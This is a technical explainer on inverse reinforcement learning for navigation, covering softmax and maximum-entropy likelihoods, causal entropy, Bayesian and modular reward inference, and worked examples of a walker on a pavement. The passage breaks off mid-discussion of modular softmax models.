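# Recovering reward functions from demonstrations in visual navigation

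## What it means to infer a reward from watching an agent navigate

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state, and looks for behaviour that accumulates as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The agent that produced the behaviour, which can be a person, a robot or a program, is called the demonstrator, and the algorithm that infers the reward function is called the learner.

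Much of this work concerns navigation, where several aims compete along a single route. A pedestrian wants to reach a destination, avoid obstacles such as bollards and mostly stay on the pavement, and their route gives some indication of how they trade these aims off. Writing the trade-off down directly is hard. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe a motorway driver who must balance a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs an exact weight on each. Although both men could drive competently, they did not believe they could specify those weights with confidence. In practice, engineers often adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

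### A walker on a pavement

In this example, an agent walks down a pavement of square slabs, with a painted path running straight ahead. Some slabs off the path hold targets worth collecting, and others hold obstacles. The example simplifies a virtual reality task from *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), in which people walking in a virtual room had to collect blue spheres, avoid red cubes and follow a grey path.

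Reinforcement learning treats an agent's walk as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

The *state* is all the information the next decision needs, so that the earlier history of the walk makes no further difference. Here it includes the walker's slab, the positions of the obstacles and the targets that remain. The remaining targets must be included because a target disappears once the walker has collected it. An *observation* is what the agent's eyes or sensors deliver, which can be less than the state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a satellite-positioning receiver that measures a robot's position but not its heading. On the pavement, an obstacle hidden behind a parked van is part of the state but missing from the observation.

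An *action* is a step ahead, back, left or right. The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of ending up in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. On dry slabs the walker always lands on the slab it steps towards, but on ice it may land on a neighbouring slab instead. The *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each step. Suppose the walker gets 10 for reaching a target, −8 for treading on an obstacle, 1 for each slab of path and 0 for any other slab. Many robotics papers use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

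Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, and the *return* is the discounted total along a walk:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect after taking that action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

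Some numbers make the difference between reward and value easier to see. Put the walker on the path with three steps left. A target lies two slabs to the left and one ahead, and an obstacle lies one slab to the left and one ahead. Three of the possible walks come out like this:

| Walk | Rewards in order | Return at γ = 0.8 | Return at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, then on along the path | 1, 1, 1 | 2.44 | 1.39 |
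| Left, then round the obstacle to the target | 0, 0, 10 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Left, then over the obstacle to the target | 0, −8, 10 | 0 | −1.5 |

Stepping left earns a reward of 0, and stepping ahead earns 1. But if the walker then goes around the obstacle, stepping left has a Q-value of 6.4 with a discount factor of 0.8, compared with 2.44 for stepping ahead. Under a policy that tramples over the obstacle, stepping left has a Q-value of 0. With the same rewards but a discount factor below about 0.39, the target is too far away to be worth the detour, and staying on the path is best.

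### The inverse problem

In the forward problem, the learner has all of these ingredients, or can sample them, and looks for a good policy. In the inverse problem, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it, the learner has the demonstrator's states, actions, transition function and discount factor, but not its reward function $R$. The learner also has either a set of demonstrated trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions $(s_0,a_0), (s_1,a_1), \dots$, or occasionally the demonstrator's whole policy. It looks for a reward function $\hat{R}$ that best explains the demonstrations.

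"Best explains" needs pinning down. On a strict reading, every action the demonstrator took must be optimal under the inferred reward. Writing $Q^*_{\hat{R}}$ for the Q-value when the agent goes on to act as well as possible, the requirement is

$$Q^*_{\hat{R}}(s, a_{\text{demo}}) \ge Q^*_{\hat{R}}(s, a) \quad \text{for every alternative action } a$$

in every state the demonstrator visited. Suppose the learner already has every number in the pavement example except the reward for a target, and sees the walker step left. With a discount factor of 0.8, left is optimal only if the target's reward, shrunk to 0.64 of its size by two steps of delay, is at least 2.44. So the target is worth at least 3.8. One step has produced one inequality, and a longer walk would produce many. Real walkers make mistakes, so most methods relax the requirement and assume only that better actions are more probable,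 for instance through the softmax choice model, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its value.

The problem has many solutions. A walker who goes straight on might have a discount factor of 0.3 and value the target at 10, or have a discount factor of 0.8 and value it at 3. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

How much it matters to recover the true reward depends on what the reward will be used for. Zhang and colleagues needed the reward values themselves because they were studying how much people value keeping to a path or avoiding an obstacle. They also treated the discount factor as an unknown that could differ between people and tasks. Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward function. Their algorithm can find such a policy without recovering the true reward, as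 they acknowledge.

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, partly as a way to model humans and animals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it and named two uses, teaching a machine a skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then proposed choosing the one that most sharply separates that policy from worse ones, which linear programming can find efficiently. Two of their three algorithms require the demonstrator's entire policy, while the third works from a finite set of trajectories, which is all that someone watching a real walker would have. Abbeel and Ng then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, measurable properties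 of a state such as "on the path" or "touching an obstacle", and searched for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the demonstrator's. If the totals match closely, the policy's performance is also close to the demonstrator's for any true weights within a fixed bound on their size.

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tests its algorithm on a simulated motorway. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the algorithm reproduced every style. The weights it learned mostly made sense. Collisions got a weight of −0.077 in the nice style, +0.234 in the nasty one, and 0.009 for a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars. These results are suggestive rather than conclusive,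 because a person chose the final policy for each style by inspecting the candidates, and there was no true reward to check the weights against.

### Copying actions instead

Behaviour cloning learns a policy directly from demonstrations, without inferring a reward. It treats each demonstrated state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label, then fits a model, now usually a neural network, by minimising the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions. It needs no transition function and no planning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes behaviour cloning, which learns *how* an expert solves a task, from reward inference, which asks *why* the expert behaves that way.

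The best-known weakness of cloning is covariate shift. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, each small error by a cloned policy carries the agent further from the states in the demonstrations, the policy's predictions get worse, and the errors compound. One remedy, DAgger, runs the cloned policy, has the expert label the states it reached with the actions they would have taken, and retrains the policy on the enlarged data. This helps, but the expert has to stay available.

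The main argument for inferring a reward is that it may carry over to a new layout. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may reproduce the expert's right turn at a particular junction but give no guidance at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a learned preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can be applied to any street. Arora and Doshi add that even a change in the noise of the transition function can make a learned policy unusable. On the pavement, a policy copied on a dry day may pass right beside the obstacles, which is risky on ice. The −8 for treading on an obstacle still applies, and an agent that has the new transition function can use that reward to plan again.

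Abbeel and Ng offer some evidence from a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried reward. Their algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories. A baseline that copied the demonstrator's recorded action where there was one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The comparison somewhat favours IRL, because the learner's features marked exactly the regions on which the reward depended and the baseline was crude. A modern network that takes in the relative positions of targets and obstacles could apply much of what it learned to a new pavement without using any reward, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list generalisation to unseen situations as a benefit of imitation in general.

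Ballentine and Cowlagi (2025) report a more recent test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Minimum-Exposure Paths in Spatiotemporally Varying Scalar Fields*. Their simulated vehicle crosses a grid to a fixed goal while limiting its exposure to a "threat field", a map of how hazardous each place is. They trained an IRL model on a small set of such paths and report low error even on threat fields absent from training. The setting is easier because every move is certain to succeed and the state is fully visible. They also acknowledge that IRL takes more computation than cloning, since it typically alternates between updating the reward and retraining a policy.

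Besides transfer, a learner can use an inferred reward to predict what someone will do next, and Arora and Doshi cite applications to taxi routes, pedestrian movements and patrols. A reward can also serve as an explanation. A person can read and dispute an estimate that one walker values a target at ten slabs of path and another at four, which is hard to do with the parameters of a cloned network. The explanation rests on the assumption that the walker was maximising something of roughly this form.

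### Two senses of "visual"

Researchers use "visual" for two different arrangements. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people wore a head-mounted display and steered by what it showed them, but the model of their behaviour took in no images. It worked from distances to the path, the targets and the obstacles, which the experimenters could compute because they had built the virtual room. For the model, the room was therefore not much different from the grid of slabs.

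The walker did not have the learner's list of positions. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, point out that people never have access to the true state of the world, including their own exact walking speed or the distance to the next foothold. They act on beliefs formed from noisy and ambiguous measurements. An ordinary Markov decision process suits chess, where the pieces on the board are the whole state. For walking, Rothkopf and Hayhoe prefer a partially observable version, in which the agent has only a belief about the state. The difference between the walker's beliefs and the learner's data can distort an inferred reward. If a walker clips an obstacle they had not noticed, a learner with the full list of positions may conclude that they did not much mind hitting it.

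In the other arrangement, the learner has to work from camera images. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of how robots navigate among people, describes an early example in which Kim and Pineau learned a cost function using features from an RGB-D camera, which records depth along with colour. Such a learner isn't given a list of obstacles, so it has to turn pixels into something it can assign rewards to. A common intermediate step is to build a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the ground around the robot filled in from its sensors. Interpreting the images adds a second source of error. If the robot drives through a flower bed, the learner may have given flower beds too high a reward, or it may have mistaken this one for grass, and the route alone isn't enough to tell which.

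## How a demonstrator's choices become evidence about its reward

Most learners allow for a demonstrator's mistakes by using a *likelihood*, a formula that gives the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate reward function. A careless step then makes the true reward look less likely without ruling it out.

### Scoring one action at a time

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each action by its Q-value. Under their softmax choice model, a demonstrator in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

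$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}$$

where $Q^*_R$ is the optimal Q-value, as before. The randomness parameter $\beta$ (Ramachandran and Amir write $\alpha$) sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. On the pavement, stepping left had a Q-value of 6.4 and stepping ahead 2.44. If those were the only options, the walker would step left 98% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Only the difference between Q-values matters, so cheap mistakes are common and expensive ones rare.

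The model also assumes that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward, not exploring, and that each choice depends only on the current state. The probability of a whole record is then the product of the single-step probabilities, and Bayes' theorem turns it into a distribution over reward functions:

$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

The prior $P(R)$ represents what the learner assumes about the reward before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible reward, and for planning problems a prior that gives most states low reward and a few, such as goals, very high reward. Their method produces a *posterior*, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward given the demonstrations. They prefer the posterior mean to the most probable reward, because posteriors in IRL typically have several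 peaks and the tallest may not represent the rest. They also prove that the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior.

### Scoring a whole path

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attach the probability to a complete path instead. Write $f_\zeta$ for the feature totals along a path $\zeta$, such as its number of steps and its number of grass cells, and $\theta$ for the reward weights. Then

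$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}}$$

Paths with the same total reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

The exponential comes from a problem that Abbeel and Ng left open: many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because any other would favour some paths for reasons the features don't supply. Maximising $-\sum P \log P$ while holding the expected feature totals at the demonstrator's values, and the probabilities at a sum of 1, gives the condition

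$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta^\top f_\zeta + \lambda = 0$$

for every path, and hence $P(\zeta) \propto e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}$. The reward weights enter as the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match.

The two likelihoods can differ even when every route is equally good. Ziebart and colleagues describe three routes from A to B with the same reward. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then split. Under the path model, each route has a probability of one third. Under the action model, the driver picks each road out of A half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The action model gives different percentages for the return trip from B to A, even though the roads and rewards are the same.

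The two models differ in how they value a junction further on. In the action model, a junction is worth as much as its best continuation, so a second equally good road adds nothing. The path model also amounts to a softmax at each step, but its "soft" value adds up the alternatives, $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, so two equally good roads are worth $\ln 2$ more than one. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) adds a parameter $k$ to this sum that interpolates between the two models. With $\beta = 1$, the shared road in the three-route example gets two thirds of the traffic at $k = 1$, 52% at $k = 10$, and half as $k$ goes to infinity.

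Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described road type, speed, lanes and turns. After fitting the models on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from origin and destination. The path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. This gain over the action model is real but small. The gain in average log probability is more impressive, at −6.85 for the path model against −7.91 for the action model, which means the path model typically gave a driver's actual route almost three times the probability. Some of that gain may come from the fitting, where the team saved time by comparing each route only with a set of reasonably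 good alternatives, because having fewer alternatives leaves more probability for each route.

### When the outcome is partly luck

The path formula applies when an action always has the same result, as when a left turn on a road map always leads to the same street. It has to be adapted when the result is uncertain, for example on an icy pavement. Ziebart and colleagues do this by multiplying each path's score by the probabilities of the transitions along it. They justify this approximation by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

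*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a small example in which the adapted path formula goes badly wrong. An agent can take a safe two-step detour to a goal worth 1, or a one-step shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's expected return is −49.5, so a sensible agent would take the detour. With a discount factor of 0.2, the formula gives the successful shortcut a score of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1} \approx 1.36$, the detour $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, and the failed shortcut practically zero. It therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut 53% of the time and almost never ends in the bad state, as if the agent could choose the good outcome by giving up $\ln 2$ of reward. The same error affects inference. With the goal's reward fixed at 1, no penalty on the bad state, however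 large, can make this model predict the detour more than 47% of the time, so a learner would have to invent some reward along the detour to explain a cautious demonstrator.

Maximum *causal* entropy IRL, which Ziebart developed later, removes the fault. The entropy of a whole path has a part that comes from the agent's choices and a part that comes from the world's randomness. Maximising the total gives the agent a bonus for gambling. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action given what the agent knows when it acts:

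$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The policy that maximises this while matching the demonstrator's feature totals follows a recursion much like ordinary planning:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

The Q-value now includes the average over $s'$, so the −100 counts in full and the agent takes the detour. The causal model and the path model are identical when every outcome is certain, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes.

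Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the adapted path formula. They show that, among all distributions that match the demonstrator's feature totals, it is the closest to the world's own randomness, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This gives the formula a stronger mathematical justification, but it doesn't answer the objection, because even the closest distribution can require lucky outcomes that no agent could arrange.

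### The gradient and the algorithm

Fitting the weights means climbing the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Let $\tilde f$ be the demonstrator's average feature totals per path. When outcomes are certain, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \theta^\top \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$$

Its first term has gradient $\tilde f$. For the second,

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_\zeta f_\zeta\, e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

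which is the average feature total that the current weights predict. So

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta = \tilde f - \sum_s D_s f_s$$

where $D_s$ is the expected state visitation, the number of times the predicted agent passes through $s$. If the demonstrator crosses less grass than the current weights predict, the weight on grass goes down. At the top of the climb the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies.

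The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is hopeless on any real map. The algorithm gets $D_s$ from two sweeps over the states:

1. *Backward pass.* Starting at the final step and working back to the start, compute $Q$, $V$ and $\pi$ from the recursion above. The result is a policy for the current weights.
2. *Forward pass.* Put all the probability on the start state and push it through the policy and the transition function, one step at a time. Adding up the probability that each state receives gives $D_s$.
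3. *Update.* Move the weights a small distance along $\tilde f - \sum_s D_s f_s$, then go back to the backward pass. Stop when the gap has closed.

Snoswell and colleagues found that the sweeps in the original 2008 algorithm compute visitation only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact version recovered rewards better in their experiments and also accepts demonstrations of different lengths.

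When there are too many states to compute over all of them, a learner can estimate the expected totals from sampled paths. Guided cost learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe, draws paths from a policy that is easy to sample, weights each path by $e^{\text{reward}}$ divided by its sampling probability, and keeps retraining the policy to sample high-reward paths more often. The gradient also works when the reward isn't a weighted sum of features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) backpropagates the same visitation gap through a neural network. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents the same basic path likelihood and gradient.

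### Grass or paving

Suppose a demonstrator can reach a gate by either of two routes. One has 8 steps, 4 of them on grass, and the other has 10 steps, all paved. Each step costs 1, and each grass cell costs an unknown extra amount $w$. The demonstrator takes the paved route 9 times in 10. The routes cost $8 + 4w$ and 10, so

$$\frac{P(\text{paved})}{P(\text{grass})} = e^{(8 + 4w) - 10} = 9, \qquad w = \frac{\ln 9 + 2}{4} \approx 1.05$$

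The algorithm reaches the same value of $w$ gradually. At $w = 0$ the grass route has the higher reward, so the predicted agent takes it 88% of the time and crosses an average of 3.52 grass cells per trip, while the demonstrator averages 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises $w$ to 0.31 and the second raises it to 0.54, where the predicted average is 1.82 cells. The two averages match at $w = 1.05$.

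With only one fork and no discounting, the action model gives the same answer as the path model. The answers differ if the paved route splits after the fork into two equally good paths, say along either side of a flower bed. The path model then counts two paved paths, so a smaller penalty for grass explains the same choices. Its estimate of that penalty drops to 0.88, while the action model's stays at 1.05. We should expect similar distortions when a learner works on a fine grid, where one real route can correspond to dozens of slightly different paths.

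The answer also depends on how random the learner takes the choices to be. With the randomness parameter included, $w = (\ln 9/\beta + 2)/4$:

| β | Inferred extra cost per grass cell |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| Towards infinity | 0.50 |

At an extra cost of 0.5, both routes cost 10. A demonstrator that crosses the grass one time in ten must find the routes almost equal if it chooses nearly perfectly, but must dislike grass a good deal if it chooses carelessly. Doubling every cost and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't fix the overall scale. Here, setting the step cost to 1 fixes it. Observing choices between a second pair of routes with a different mix of length and grass would help more than observing more choices between the first pair, because the two resulting equations determine the ratio of grass cost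 to step cost whatever $\beta$ is.

The learner's estimate of $w$ becomes more precise as it observes more trips. With $\beta = 1$ and a flat prior on $w$, nine paved trips out of ten give a 90% credible interval from about 0.73 to 1.79. Ninety out of a hundred narrow it to roughly 0.93 to 1.21. If the demonstrator took the paved route every time, the likelihood would keep increasing with $w$, and only an informative prior or a penalty on large weights would keep the estimate finite.

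Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on which way to err with $\beta$ in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated demonstrators at four settings of $\beta$, from random to optimal, and trained learners that assumed each of these settings. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a more random demonstrator than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. They measured how much probability the learner put on the best action, not the error in the reward, so the finding doesn't directly settle what to assume about the grass.

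### A walker who always passes on the left

The softmax model allows for mistakes but treats them as random, as Gleave and Toyer point out. People also repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a walker passes bollards on the left 19 times in 20, purely from habit, when the right-hand side is just as quick. A learner with a feature for "left of a bollard" will infer a reward of $\ln 19$, or about 2.9, for passing on that side. More data will only narrow the interval around 2.9, not correct the error.

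Without a feature for the side on which the walker passes, the habit is attributed to other features. If each bollard has a grass cell on its left and a paved cell on its right, a walker who goes left 9 times in 10 appears to gain 2.2 in reward from each grass cell. The same person could appear to dislike grass at the gate and like it among the bollards.

A false preference may be harmless for predicting the walker on the same street, but it matters when the layout changes. A reward of 2.9 implies that the walker would accept nearly three extra steps to stay on the left, whereas a habit might disappear once the left route is even one step longer. Demonstrations in which the left route is longer can test this. If it is two steps longer, a walker with a real preference of that size would still go left 72% of the time. A walker whose habit ignores distance would still go left about 95% of the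 time, and one who easily abandons the habit would do so well below 72% of the time.

Some consistent errors come from false beliefs, and *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) proposes a way to handle them. The method records people on training tasks whose rewards are known and fits the transition function they seem to have in mind, which may differ from the real one. It then uses these beliefs to infer what the same people want in new tasks. In the pavement example, the method could find that a walker wrongly thinks the right-hand slabs are slippery, and so avoid wrongly inferring a preference for the left. But a learner that watches strangers in the street doesn't know their rewards in any task, so it can explain the same detour by either an odd belief or an odd preference.

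### Computing the posterior

The posterior in the grass example can be worked out by hand, but Ramachandran and Amir gave every state its own reward, so they had to sample from the posterior instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change to one state's reward, which it accepts or rejects according to how well the changed reward function explains the behaviour. The reward functions it visits form a sample from the posterior. But the algorithm has to plan again whenever a change alters the best policy, and it may need thousands of samples. Methods of this kind have stayed confined to small problems.

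Q-based variational IRL, the method that Bajgar and colleagues introduced, avoids most of the planning by working backwards. Going from rewards to Q-values means solving a planning problem. Going from Q-values to rewards takes one subtraction:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

On the pavement, stepping left has a Q-value of 6.4, and the best Q-value on the next slab is 8. The reward for the step is therefore $6.4 - 0.8 \times 8 = 0$, which is correct.

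The method learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, plus a short vector. The similarity between two of these vectors sets the correlation between their Q-values, and together the outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution. The correlations are essential because the data often determine the differences between Q-values far more precisely than the Q-values themselves. This is because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

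The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance, combining actions two at a time. The softmax probability averaged over uncertain Q-values has no exact formula, so the method uses a closed-form approximation. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied distribution over rewards close to the prior.

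Bajgar and colleagues checked the result on 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells, small enough for a slow sampling method to supply a reference posterior. Each method received five demonstrations of five steps each. The true reward of a cell fell inside the new method's 90% credible interval about 90% of the time, as it should. The 90% intervals from AVRIL, an earlier fast method, were far too narrow and contained the true reward only 52% of the time. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100, policies based on the posterior mean scored 71 for the new method and 75 for the slow sampler.

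They also trained it on two Atari games from raw pixels, which they report as a first for Bayesian IRL. In Pong it scored 19.7, close to the 20.0 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't produce a posterior. In Space Invaders it scored 701, against 740 for IQ-Learn and 597 for behaviour cloning. These scores measure how well it plays, and nobody has a reference posterior for Atari to check its uncertainty against. Outside small grids, the method also needs a hand-set weight to balance the demonstrations against the prior, and this weight partly determines the width of the posterior.

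The demonstrators in these tests were programs that chose their actions by the softmax rule, and in the main experiments the learner received the $\beta$ that had generated the data. The good calibration on the grids was therefore shown for demonstrators that fit the model. If a walker has a fixed habit of passing on the left, the learner could still form a narrow posterior around the wrong reward.

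## Separate reward weights for targets, obstacles and paths

PolicyWalk has to plan so often because every state has its own unknown reward. A learner can avoid most of that planning if it already knows where the rewards are and lacks only their sizes. On the pavement, we might assume that the walker cares only about targets, obstacles and the path, which leaves three reward weights to estimate. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, built an algorithm on this idea to study how people walk. Earlier models represented targets as attractive forces and obstacles as repulsive ones. These models reproduce average paths well, but it is unclear what the forces correspond to in the walker's mind. Rothkopf and Ballard wanted to use the short recordings that an experiment can provide to estimate how much each task is worth to an individual.

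### One small problem per task

They split the walk into *modules*, one for each component task. A module is a Markov decision process with its own states, transition function and reward. All the modules share the same actions, because the walker has only one body. The obstacle module's state consists of the distance and direction to an obstacle, and the target module's state is the equivalent for a target. The path module uses the distance from the centre line and the walker's heading. The Q-value of a step is the sum of its Q-values in the modules:

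$$Q(s,a) = \sum_n Q^{(n)}(s^{(n)}, a)$$

Using separate modules greatly reduces the number of states. Each module in the simulation has 121 states, so three modules have 363. A single process that tracked all three tasks together would need a state for every combination, or $121^3$ (about 1.77 million). A fourth module of the same size would add 121 states to the modular version but multiply the joint version's total by 121.

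The fitting is also quick. Doubling a module's reward doubles its Q-values, because the best policy for that module alone stays the same. The learner can therefore solve each module once for a reward of 1, store the resulting Q-function $Q_1^{(n)}$, and write

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_n w_n\, Q_1^{(n)}(s^{(n)}, a), \qquad \sum_n w_n = 1$$

Only the weights $w_n$ remain unknown, and the learner finds them by maximum likelihood with no further planning. Making the weights sum to 1 fixes the overall scale, just as setting the step cost to 1 did for the walker at the gate. The learner must still assume a value for the randomness parameter $\beta$.

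A module's influence depends on how often it gives reward as well as on its weight, so the weights are not shares of importance. A target gives reward once, when the walker reaches it, while the path gives reward for as long as the walker stays on it. Over a long stretch, a weight of 0.2 on the path can count for more than a weight of 0.5 on targets. Summing the modules' rewards also requires a common scale. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) simulated a rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit's overall score fell. This sensitivity to scale makes it harder for engineers to combine modules from different teams, but it helps IRL, which can only recover weights that affect behaviour.

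### The simulated pavement

Rothkopf and Ballard tested the method on an avatar, a simulated human figure, walking down a pavement. The setting came from an earlier model of a litter-collecting avatar, which Sprague, Ballard and Robinson described in *Modeling Embodied Visual Behaviors*. With reward weights of 0.5 for targets, 0.3 for obstacles and 0.2 for the path, the avatar did all three tasks. It left the pavement and walked through obstacles when all the weight was on targets, and wandered into the corners when all the weight was on obstacles.

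For each test, the two researchers chose a set of weights and let the avatar walk for 300 steps, or about 40 m, before moving it to a new random layout. The learner then estimated the weights from the recorded states and actions. They ran 100 simulations for every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, and ran further tests with less data, fewer objects and noisier measurements. Their main error figures look inconsistent at first:

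| Test | Reported error in the weights |
|---|---|
| All combinations, no sparsity penalty | About 0.1 for most, never above 0.3 |
| All combinations, with sparsity penalty | Below 0.15 for almost all |
| Target or obstacle weight set to zero | Below 0.08 |
| A single walk of 300 steps | 0.02 |

The 0.02 is probably in different units from the other errors. The text calls it a root mean square error, like the others, but the graph's caption calls it a mean squared error. If the caption is right, the root mean square error is $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14, in line with the other tests.

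Guessing one third for every weight would give a root mean square error of about 0.27 over the whole grid, so the learner did much better than a guess. But an error of 0.1 is still large enough to turn true weights of 0.5 for targets and 0.3 for obstacles into estimates of 0.38 and 0.42, which would reverse their order.

The estimates became unreliable when the pavement had fewer than about 20 targets or 20 obstacles, because the avatar then passed through too few of the relevant module's states. They remained reliable when the researchers randomly shifted the observed states to neighbouring cells. The cells are small near an object and large far away, but the Q-values change little between distant cells, so a mistake about a distant object has little effect on the estimates.

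The gain from the sparsity penalty is harder to interpret. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which normally pushes small weights to zero. But when weights are non-negative and sum to 1, that sum is always 1, so the penalty is the same whether or not the weights are sparse. It could still have affected the estimates, because the fitting procedure enforced the sum-to-one rule only approximately. Rothkopf and Ballard also chose the penalty strength that gave the smallest total error across the tested settings, which requires knowing the true weights, and these are unknown for a real walker. The Dirichlet prior they propose for a Bayesian version of the method would be a better way to favour sparse weights, because with parameters below 1 it concentrates probability where some weights are close to zero.

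All of these tests show that the learner can recover weights from a demonstrator that matches its model. The avatar chose its steps using module Q-values, and the learner had the same modules and state space. The tests don't show whether people walk like this. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues investigated that question.

### One softmax or three

With the modules' Q-values added up, the softmax choice model becomes

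$$P(a \mid s, w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_n w_n Q_1^{(n)}(s^{(n)},a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta \sum_n w_n Q_1^{(n)}(s^{(n)},b)\right)}$$

Rothkopf and Ballard start from this formula, but then replace it with a separate softmax for each module and multiply the results:

$$\prod_n \frac{\exp\left(\beta w_n Q_1^{(n)}(s^{(n)},a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta w_n Q_1^{(n)}(s^{(n)},b)\right)}$$

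They present this as a rearrangement, but it changes the value because it replaces the sum of products in the denominator with a product of sums.

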